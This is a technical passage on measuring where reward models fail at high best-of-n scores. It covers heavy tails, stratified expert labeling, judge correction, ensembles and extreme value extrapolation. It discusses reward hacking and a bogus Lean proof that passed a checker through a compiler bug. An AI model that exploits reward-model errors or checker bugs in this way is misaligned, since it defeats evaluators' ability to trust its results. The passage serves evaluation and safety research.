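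If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the evidence that an answer is right keeps getting stronger as its score rises. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the evidence gets weaker at very high scores, because an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19.

For the heavy-tailed column, Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n is most accurate at n = 11. With five degrees of freedom, which makes large errors rarer, the best n is 22 to 24. With 30 degrees of freedom, simulated quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A better reward model delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. In one set of simulations, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from n = 12 to n = 32.

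If a reward model's errors are normal on nearly all responses but heavy-tailed on even one in a million, the highest scores will eventually come from those rare responses.

An evaluator with marked responses can look for these patterns by plotting the share of wrong answers that score above each level, with the share on a logarithmic scale. The line keeps getting steeper if the errors are normal, becomes straight if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed. But the plot ends at the highest score in the pool, so seeing the one-in-a-million errors would take millions of responses.

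### Ten thousand responses per problem

The table assumes that right and wrong answers have the same distribution of errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) drop that assumption in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score a much deeper pool from an earlier project, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. The problems came from mathematics and programming benchmarks.

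Best-of-n picks a right answer when the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The top score usually comes from the group with the higher average when n is small, and from the group with the wider spread when n is large. If scores are normally distributed, with right answers averaging higher and wrong answers more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero.

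The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the point where the best wrong answer catches up:

n* = exp[(gap between means)² / (2 × (gap between standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, but the standard deviation of wrong answers is larger by 0.25. The ratio of these gaps is 4, so the crossover comes when √(2 ln n) = 4, which puts n* at about 2,981. A pool of 256 responses per problem would be too small to show it. The value of n* is also very sensitive to the gap in standard deviation. It is 259 if the gap is 0.3 and about 268,000 if the gap is 0.2.

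Accuracy starts to fall well before the crossover, and Yano and colleagues caution that n* is not the exact best value of n. Suppose half of the answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25. An exact calculation shows accuracy rising from 50% at n = 1 to a peak of 74% at about n = 32. It then falls to 71% at n = 256, 63% at n = 2,981 and 50% at about n = 44,000. An audit with 256 responses per problem would show only the first three points of this drop, which are hard to distinguish from noise.

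The real scores often had the worrying pattern. Right answers had the higher average score for all six reward models on all three sets of mathematics responses, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and response set. Yano and colleagues found both features together in about 71% of individual cases.

If the scores were normal, best-of-n would eventually fail in all of those cases. Yet accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, and for four reward models with full results it rose by 3 to 6 points between n = 32 and n = 8,192. Some of the crossovers may lie beyond 10,000 responses. A wide spread can also come from the low end of the distribution. On GSM8K, wrong answers' scores stretched further below the middle than above it for all six reward models, so much of the extra spread came from wrong answers that correctly got very low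 scores. Those low scores don't harm best-of-n. A better comparison would measure spread only among the highest-scoring right and wrong answers.

On the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy fell sharply as n increased, from 16% at n = 32 to 4% at n = 8,192 with one reward model. This fall was not visible in the average over all problems, which is a good reason to report results for individual problems too. But accuracy is likely to fall steeply in any group of problems chosen because they failed. At n = 8,192, the same response out of 10,000 is selected more than half the time, so one wrong answer that scored high by chance can make a problem look like a failure.

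### What a pass mark leaves out

An elegant program and a barely readable one get the same label if they are marked only right or wrong and both pass. Once nearly all of the highest-scoring responses are right, the calibration curve is near 100% and can't show whether the reward model gives higher scores to the better-written ones.

The best evidence about how much this leaves out comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, uses automated tests to mark proposed fixes. The paper compares those tests with the judgment of open-source maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

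The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI fixes. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the AI systems' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. For the second group, the tests correctly showed that the code worked but didn't measure the other qualities maintainers want. The AI systems couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. The tests rarely failed a valid fix. Maintainers reviewed fixes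 that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem.

If false passes are equally common among wrong answers at every score, the calibration curve is too high but still falls where true accuracy falls. If they are more common at the highest scores, they can hide a fall in true accuracy. Suppose 60% of middle-scoring programs are right and the tests pass 10% of the wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 64%. Among the highest-scoring programs, 50% are right but the tests pass 40% of the wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 70%. Measured accuracy rises by six points between the two groups, although true accuracy falls by ten.

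The second pattern is plausible if the reward model favors polished code whose faults appear only in unusual cases. METR's study can't show whether it occurs, because a reward model did not select the study's fixes. An evaluator could ask maintainers to review passing programs from the middle and the top of the score range, which would take far fewer judgments than labeling everything by hand.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

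These experiments do not show that a reward model whose highest scores are reliable in mathematics will also have reliable highest scores for essays or advice. The PPE results give reason to doubt this even between checkable tasks. Six reward models failed at programming, yet on the other four tasks the eighth of responses they scored highest was better than average. An evaluator who tested only mathematics would have missed all six failures.

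Open-ended writing differs more from mathematics than programming does. A reward model can often identify a wrong answer to a familiar problem from its final line, but an essay has no final answer to check. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. Checkable tasks can therefore reveal a fault more reliably than they can rule one out. If a reward model gives high scores to long, confident wrong answers that a program can catch, a developer should suspect that it does the same on tasks that can't be checked.

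### Proofs that a computer can check

The range of checkable work has grown quickly in 2026 because AI systems can now write long formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every logical step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step. Until recently, writing one took so much human effort that few important results had one.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of copies of its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate results. Anthropic staff wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. For comparison, after Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before they found a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

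A program can now check a result before any person has. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a 166-page written proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, along with a version in Lean. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that Lean had confirmed the proof, while the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink thought nobody had yet completely verified it by hand. Few people could rate work like this, and they would need months.

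Evaluators already use formal proofs to grade models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos* is a benchmark of open mathematical problems that requires a model to prove a conjecture or its negation in Lean. Its designers chose proofs over concrete answers, such as a graph with some rare property, partly because programs that check such answers sometimes accept wrong ones and reject right ones. The pool that Yano and colleagues used also includes formal mathematics problems, but they report score statistics only for ordinary ones.

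The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to make sure the statement means what it should. When a problem had no formal statement, Epoch AI generated one automatically and had a mathematician compare it with the original problem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's main community library.

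Checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean's logical definition of a text-handling function gave an empty result where its compiled version returned a whole sentence. A proof that used both versions could derive a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The core of the checker was sound, and listing the proof's assumptions exposed an extra one, that the compiler is correct. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not need that extra assumption. Still, training a language model to pass a checker would reinforce any such trick the model found, so evaluators should inspect the assumptions of every proof they count as correct.

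Formal proofs work best as labels when the responses are written in Lean. If a reward model scores proofs in ordinary prose, a person or an AI system must first translate each one into Lean. The translation can fail even when the original proof is correct, and it can succeed when the original is wrong, because the translator may have repaired the error. For example, an AI system that formalized Wiles's flawed 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have filled the gap on its own, and the checker would have accepted the result.

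## How far can a few trusted labels be stretched?

Most tasks have no program that can mark the answers, so trusted labels have to come from careful experts, and an evaluator may be able to afford only 1,000 of them. If the evaluator labels 1,000 responses chosen at random, about 10 will be in the top 1% by proxy score. Dividing the score range into five bands, one of which is the top 1%, and labeling 200 responses from each would raise that number to 200. Suppose 30% of the responses in the top 1% are failures. The standard error of the estimated failure rate there is √(0.3 × 0.7 / number of labels), which is about 14 percentage points with 10 labels and 3 points with 200.

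This works because scoring takes little compute. The evaluator can score and rank 20,000 responses, which puts 200 in the top 1%, and send only the responses it selects to an expert.

### Combining the bands

The table gives invented failure rates for five bands, along with the weight that best-of-64 puts on each.

| Score band | Share of all responses | Failure rate in 200 labels | Weight in best-of-64 |
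|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 1% | 80% | almost 0 |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 50% | almost 0 |
| 10% to 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 90% to 99% | 9% | 10% | 52.4% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 30% | 47.4% |

Of the 1,000 labeled responses, 38% are failures, but this overstates the overall rate because the evaluator oversampled the extremes. To estimate the rate for all responses, the evaluator multiplies each band's failure rate by the band's share of all responses and adds the results, which gives 22.5%. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling with reweighting. It makes the overall estimate less precise, with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of the 1.3 points that 1,000 labels spread at random would give.

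The evaluator can use the same labels to answer a different question by changing the weights. The weights in the last column give an estimated failure rate of 19.5% for best-of-64, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Labels spread at random would give a standard error of about 7 points. This calculation treats every response in a band alike. If failures become more common toward the top of a band, the evaluator should weight each label by its position u, using the best-of-n weight n uⁿ⁻¹.

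The evaluator should form the bands by rank within each prompt, because raw scores are not comparable across prompts. The evaluator should also spread the labels over many prompts. If the 200 labels in the top band come from 20 prompts with ten responses each, and failures on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the labels are only as informative as 36 independent ones.

Retraining the reward model also uses up labels. In the example, each label from the middle band represents 80 times as many responses as a label from the top band. If a retrained reward model moves one of those labeled responses into its own top 1%, that label will outweigh dozens of others there, so the new top band needs new labels.

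### Deciding where the labels go

Dividing the labels equally among the bands is a reasonable hedge when the evaluator has several questions. For a single question, the standard error is lowest when each band gets labels in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of outcomes within it. For best-of-64 in the example, about 580 labels would go to the top 1% and 420 to the next 9%, which would lower the standard error to 1.2 points.

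Nobody knows those standard deviations before collecting labels, but one option is to guess them from an automatic scorer's confidence. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data that people had already labeled in full, revealing only the labels that each sampling plan included. One dataset covered 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence. The paper divided each system's answers into ten score bands and compared labeling 25 answers per band with a plan that labeled fewer answers where the scorer was confident.

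For one system, the confidence-based plan halved squared error by moving labels away from the five lowest bands, where all the answers within each band had the same label. For another, the scorer was almost certain that the answers in the top band had good support, so the plan cut that band from 25 labels to five. But people found support for only 77% of those answers, and squared error rose by 72%. When the researchers made the scorer's probabilities more extreme, the plan did worse in 26 of 27 tests.

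The second result means that this kind of plan can remove labels from the top score band, where hidden failures matter most, because an automatic scorer is most likely to approve a reward model's highest-scoring responses with confidence. Setting a minimum number of labels for every band prevents that.

### When no failures turn up

Suppose all 200 labels in the top 1% come back clean. The observed failure rate is zero and so is the usual standard error, but some failures may remain. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that m random labels all miss it is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives

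p ≈ 3/m.

By the rule of three, 200 labels with no failures put the failure rate in the band below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Ten clean labels, the number from random sampling, would only put it below 26% (the approximation gives 30%). These bounds hold only if experts catch every failure they see. If they catch only half, the 1.5% bound doubles to 3%.

The bound also applies to the whole band, and the remaining failures could all be at its top. If every response in the top 0.01% were a failure, a random sample of 200 labels from the top 1% would still include none of them 13% of the time. Best-of-10,000 would pick one of those failures 63% of the time.

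To check the top 0.01% equally well, the evaluator needs another 200 labels there, which requires about two million scored responses. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds only a fixed number of labels, but the language model must write, and the reward model must score, ten times as many responses.

### Which responses decide best-of-n

When each prompt has a fixed pool of responses, the evaluator can replace the bands with exact weights. A response's weight is its chance of winning best-of-n, given by the same rank formula used for the marked mathematics and programming problems. Gui and colleagues note that multiplying each response's true quality by its weight and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected true quality, for every n up to the size of the pool.

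Take four responses whose qualities, from lowest to highest score, are 2, 5, 8 and 6. For best-of-2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is

0 × 2 + 1/6 × 5 + 2/6 × 8 + 3/6 × 6 = 6.5.

The lowest-ranked response doesn't need a label, because it cannot win. For best-of-3, only the top two responses matter, with a weight of 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. For best-of-4, only the top one matters.

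Larger pools save more labels. With 256 responses per prompt, the 16 highest-scoring responses carry 99.1% of the weight for best-of-64. If quality runs from 0 to 1, leaving the other 240 unlabeled changes the estimate by less than 0.01. For best-of-256, the evaluator needs only one label per prompt, so 500 prompts require 500 labels rather than 128,000.

The evaluator can estimate best-of-64 from one label per prompt by randomly choosing which response to label, with probabilities equal to the weights. The average label is an unbiased estimate. With a fixed budget, labeling one response to each of many prompts is usually better than labeling 16 responses to each of a few, because prompts often differ from each other more than the top responses to a single prompt do.

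### Correcting a cheap judge

An AI judge can assess every response in a band, but it makes errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a few trusted labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 responses in the top band. Experts label 200 of them and pass 72%, while the judge passes 92% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 20 points too high, so the estimate for the band is 90 − 20 = 70%. This is slightly below the experts' 72% because the judge passes a larger share of the 200 than of the whole band, which suggests that the 200 are a little better than the rest.

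In general,

estimate = λ × (judge's average over all responses) + average of (trusted label − λ × judge's verdict) over the labeled responses.

The constant λ sets how much to rely on the judge. At λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge and averages the trusted labels. If λ does not depend on the labels, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, even if it shares the reward model's mistakes, because the evaluator uses the trusted labels to correct for the judge's errors. With a bad judge, though, the evaluator saves few trusted labels.

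A judge may be too generous in one band and too harsh in another. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates a separate correction and λ for each band, then averages the bands' estimates, weighted by each band's share of the data. The paper tests this on 2,727 machine-written summaries that people had checked for support in the source document. With ten bands based on the judge's scores, 300 human labels gave an estimate about as precise as 600 human labels without the judge or bands.

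Most of that gain may come from the bands. On three sets of human preferences, Liu and colleagues found that a linear correction cut squared error by 5% to 38% when they did not divide the responses into score bands. With ten bands, even the best possible linear correction cut it by only 1% to 3.5% (and by at most 5.3% on the question-answering data). Bands and corrections mostly use the same information. Once the responses in a band have similar scores, those scores are little help in predicting which responses are good.

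Using too many bands can also increase the error. With 100 labels, splitting each of four task types into ten bands left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five bands per type gave a smaller error.

Fisch and colleagues' confidence intervals are reliable only with many labels. When the top band has few or no failures, the rule of three or an exact binomial interval is safer. Using early labels to decide where to collect more can also make intervals too narrow. When Liu and colleagues did this and then pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

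### The limit on what a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. If the judge has assessed an unlimited number of responses, each trusted label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth 267, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,050. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better if both the labels and the verdicts are pass or fail, the evaluator samples responses uniformly at random, and the method treats the judge as a black box.

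Dorner and colleagues' main theorem bounds ρ for a weak judge. Let b be the share of the evaluated model's responses that truly pass, and let a be the share on which the judge agrees with the trusted labels. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of each trusted label. For tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, they take this condition to mean that the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

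A rule that passes every response agrees with the trusted labels on a share b of responses, so any judge that agrees with them no more often than this rule meets the theorem's condition. The table shows three such judges when 90% of responses are good.

| Judge | Agreement with trusted labels | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure and rejects an equal number of good responses | 90% | 360 |
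| Catches half the failures and rejects an equal number of good responses | 90% | 249 |
| Passes everything | 90% | 200 |

A judge with high agreement may therefore still give an inaccurate score or save few labels. A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures, PPI can make each trusted label as informative as up to four labels used without it.

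Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on expert comparisons of chatbot responses. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half only when a leading model of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge report probabilities helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when it evaluated a stronger model. The models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are involved.

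The theorem also applies within a score band, using that band's values of a and b. If 95% of the highest-scoring responses are good, a judge can more than double the value of the labels only if it agrees with experts on more than 95% of those responses, which are the hardest to judge. If only 40% are good, swapping pass and fail in the same argument gives a threshold of 60%, so a judge can help more when the top band is bad.

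Shared errors make this worse, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model will pass nearly everything in the top band. Its verdicts will then hardly vary, and verdicts that don't vary can't correlate with the trusted labels. An evaluator who measured the judge's correlation across the whole score range would expect the judge to reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but that reduction disappears at the top.

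Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings in labels are still possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there are enough data to train a specialized judge. But for overall quality at the top of the range, 200 expert labels are unlikely to substitute for many more than 400.

### Extrapolating past the last label

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate what lies beyond the labels. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record. For a wide class of distributions, the chance that a score above a high threshold exceeds it by more than x is approximately

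(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ, the extreme value index, describes the shape of the tail. Scores have an upper limit if ξ is negative and a heavy tail if it is positive. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), and σ is then the average amount by which scores exceed the threshold.

An evaluator could fit this formula separately to right and wrong responses and estimate the score above which wrong responses outnumber right ones. Suppose 200 labeled responses in the top 1% include 180 right and 20 wrong. The right ones exceed the threshold by 1 point on average and the wrong ones by 1.25 points, and ξ is zero for both. With 20 wrong responses, the 95% interval for their average excess runs from about 0.70 to 1.80 points.

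| Average excess of wrong responses | Level above which half the responses are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Never reached |
| 1.25 | Exceeded by 1 response in 3.3 million |
| 1.80 | Exceeded by 1 response in 7,800 |

The same 200 labels are compatible with a reward model that never fails in this way and with one that starts to fail before n reaches 10,000. Estimating ξ, rather than assuming its value, would widen the range further. The precision depends on the number of wrong responses in the band, so the extrapolation is least certain when the reward model appears most accurate.

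More labels would narrow the interval, but the formula would still assume that the tail continues in the same way. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, explain why data cannot establish this. Take a distribution F₁ and mix in a small share ε of another distribution, F₂, with a heavier tail:

F = (1 − ε)F₁ + εF₂.

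F₂ eventually supplies nearly all the highest values, just as rare heavy-tailed errors do. But if the number of observations times ε is small, the data will probably contain nothing from F₂. We then can't use the data to distinguish F from F₁, and can rule out F₂ only by assumption. For example, if one in 10,000 responses in the top band comes from F₂, 200 labeled responses will include none of them 98% of the time.

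That assumption is harder to defend for reward models than for rainfall. The heaviest storms are often larger versions of ordinary ones, but a reward model's highest scores may come from a different kind of text, such as a string of rare tokens. Reinforcement learning also changes which responses the language model writes, so the fitted distribution may no longer apply. An extrapolation that predicts large errors just beyond the labeled range is a good reason to collect labels there, but one that predicts no large errors is weak evidence of safety.

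### What average scores can settle

Forecasters usually compare models by scoring each forecast against what happened and averaging the scores. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that this method cannot identify properties such as the extreme value index. A reward model evaluator therefore cannot use it with held-out labels to compare tail models on those properties.

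The reason is that if one observation in a million comes from a heavier-tailed distribution, the mixture takes on the index of the heavier tail, but the average score barely changes. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this affects every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which an honest forecast does best on average. Under any such rule, two forecasts can have nearly the same expected score but very different tails.

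Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the argument proves less than it seems to. Mixing in a tiny amount of another distribution can also change the variance by any amount, yet nobody concludes that average scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They think average scores are still worthwhile for predicting yearly maxima or the size of events above a high threshold, unless the index is the only thing of interest.

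For reward models, this means estimating an average, such as the failure rate among the top 0.1% of responses, which an evaluator can do by sampling there. An average can't show whether quality would ever fall under unlimited optimization, because that depends on the limit of the tail. The evaluator should therefore sample as far into the tail as about the top 1/n of scores, for the largest n that the developer will use.

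### Choosing responses by score

Known failures are easy to find in user complaints and incident reports, but building a test set from them recreates a problem that *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes. A forecaster who always predicts a catastrophe scores well when nobody counts the false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are failures. One reward model gives low scores to 90 of the failures and to 200 good responses, while another gives low scores to everything. On a test set of only the 100 failures, the second model gets all 100 right and the first gets 90, even though the second doesn't distinguish failures from good responses at all. A test set of only responses that experts already consider excellent has the opposite flaw, since a reward model can get a perfect result by giving everything a high score.

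Giving extreme outcomes more weight doesn't fix the problem. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, so an honest forecast may no longer get the best score. A valid alternative is to score the forecast probability of exceeding each threshold, give high thresholds more weight, and include the cases where nothing extreme happened. The equivalent for a reward model is to choose responses by proxy score before anyone knows their quality, oversample the highest and lowest scores as heavily as necessary, and keep both good and bad responses.

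Known failures are still useful because even one proves that a fault exists. To estimate how common the fault is, the evaluator also has to label a random sample of the remaining responses. Suppose users complain about 100 of 100,000 high-scoring responses, and experts confirm that all 100 are failures. The experts then label 500 of the other 99,900 at random and find two more failures. Each of those 500 labels represents about 200 responses, so the estimate is roughly 400 unreported failures, all of which a count based on complaints alone would miss. Because the sample contained only two failures, the true number of unreported failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400.

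## What can be learned without trusted labels?

An evaluator with no trusted labels can compare reward models, look for unfamiliar responses, study how the scores are distributed, or search for responses with plainly wrong scores. Each method can reveal errors among the highest scores, but none can show that the highest-scoring responses are good unless the evaluator assumes something about true quality that they have no labels to check.

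### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train language models by reinforcement learning and the other only to score the results. The two average scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the one held back. Larger reward models were more robust.

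The gap suggests that the language models had learned to exploit errors peculiar to one reward model. It doesn't measure errors that both reward models share. In the earlier worked example, the proxy's error had a variance of 1. Suppose half of that variance comes from errors shared by both reward models and half from errors peculiar to each. Responses that score +3 on one reward model will then average 2.25 on the other, while their true quality averages 1.5. The gap between the two scores is 0.75, which is only half of the 1.5 by which the first model overstates quality.

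Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not conclusive, because the two models may make the same errors. If crowdworkers prefer confident answers, both models will learn that preference. A gap between the models' scores could also overstate the problem. If the held-back model gives middling scores to any unusual text, it will underrate responses that have improved. Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to have people compare language models from different stages of training, but this requires new human judgments.

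### What disagreement in an ensemble shows

An ensemble extends the comparison to several reward models and can lower a response's score when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. They tested two conservative rules. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other uses

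average score − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and give another response 1.8 each. The first response has the higher average, 2.0, but both conservative rules choose the second. The first response's lowest score is −2, and its variance is 4, so the second rule gives it 0 at λ = 0.5. The other response gets 1.8 under both rules because its scores are all the same.

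In these experiments, a gold model supplied the training labels and judged the results. With a quarter of the labels flipped, best-of-n eventually overoptimized the plain average of the five scores. With either conservative rule, the researchers saw no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Under reinforcement learning, the rules only reduced overoptimization, and preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the results.

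In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used data from people and found a limit to this approach. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mid-sized ones averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

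Reward models gave higher scores to each other's top-scoring responses when they shared their pretraining. An ensemble like the one Coste and colleagues used, in which every member starts from the same pretrained model, will therefore miss some errors that come from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues think the split-data experiment may understate reward hacking for the same reason.

Ensembles with varied pretraining worked better, but their members still shared errors. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. In one example, the reward models all gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

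The arbitrary zero point of reward model scores also causes a problem for ensembles. If one member scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the lowest score will usually be that member's, and an ensemble that uses the lowest score will behave like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

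Many later papers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. A short survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small add-ons. It reports that the add-ons were more effective against reward hacking than separate final layers. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods have drawbacks for an evaluator because members that share more of their network are likely to share more errors, and a single averaged model produces no disagreement to measure.

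Disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but agreement is only weak evidence that the score is right, as it is among AI judges. In the example where half of the error variance is shared, even the average of a very large ensemble would overstate quality by 1 at a score of +3. An evaluator who later obtains expert labels should use some of them on responses where the ensemble agrees, as well as on those where it disagrees.

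### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach is to measure how closely a response resembles those on which the reward model is likely to be reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The network's predictions should be less accurate on unusual responses than on familiar ones, so its prediction error serves as an unfamiliarity score. They then selected responses using the reward model's score minus a multiple of the unfamiliarity score. This method requires prompts and responses, but no judgments of quality.

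The researchers trained the predictor on responses to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and tested it on GSM8K, harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows each method's best accuracy at any n, followed by its accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
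| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the two scores prevented most of the decline. On the other benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better. This is strong evidence against this reward model on those tasks, but the evaluator needed the correct answers to obtain it.

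One wrong answer in the study illustrates what an unfamiliarity penalty may detect. The problem asked for the difference in weight between two people's laundry. The response halved the wrong person's load and answered 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, with a score at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. Subtracting the unfamiliarity penalty dropped it to 996th.

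However, the response also lacked the final line the instructions required, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. The same arithmetic mistake might have looked normal in the required format, and a correct solution that used an unusual method might also have looked unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity suggests that the reward model is extrapolating, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high, too low or right.

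The method is also hard to tune without labels. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on unfamiliarity and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Tuning the predictor for accuracy is not reliable either. The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

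Some tests use only the distribution of the scores. They rest on the idea that a few enormous scores may be a sign of enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a quantity X heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

In other words, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential.

A KL penalty can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If a language model writes such responses one time in 1,000 instead, its average score rises by about 1.5, but its KL divergence is only 0.013. Writing responses that score above a million, one time in a million, gives the same gain for a KL divergence of about 0.00003. With an exponential tail, where the score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), writing responses that score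 above 1,000 one time in 1,000 would raise the average by 1 at a KL divergence of about 1, and a higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed for that gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward model error is heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

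They could not observe the error, so they examined the scores, reasoning that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest values by the (k + 1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the three largest scores are 20, 10 and 8 and the fourth is 5, the estimate is the average of log 4, log 2 and log 1.6, or about 0.85. For a heavy tail that follows a power law, the estimate should stay near a fixed positive value over a range of k.

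For 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, scored by the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the estimate did not settle, and the scores looked roughly normal. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear. The researchers also searched for very high-scoring strings and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but this string was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.

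The Hill estimate depends on where zero is on the score scale, which is a serious problem for reward models. Adding 100 to all four scores in the example leaves the responses and their ranking unchanged but lowers the estimate from 0.85 to 0.07. More data reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

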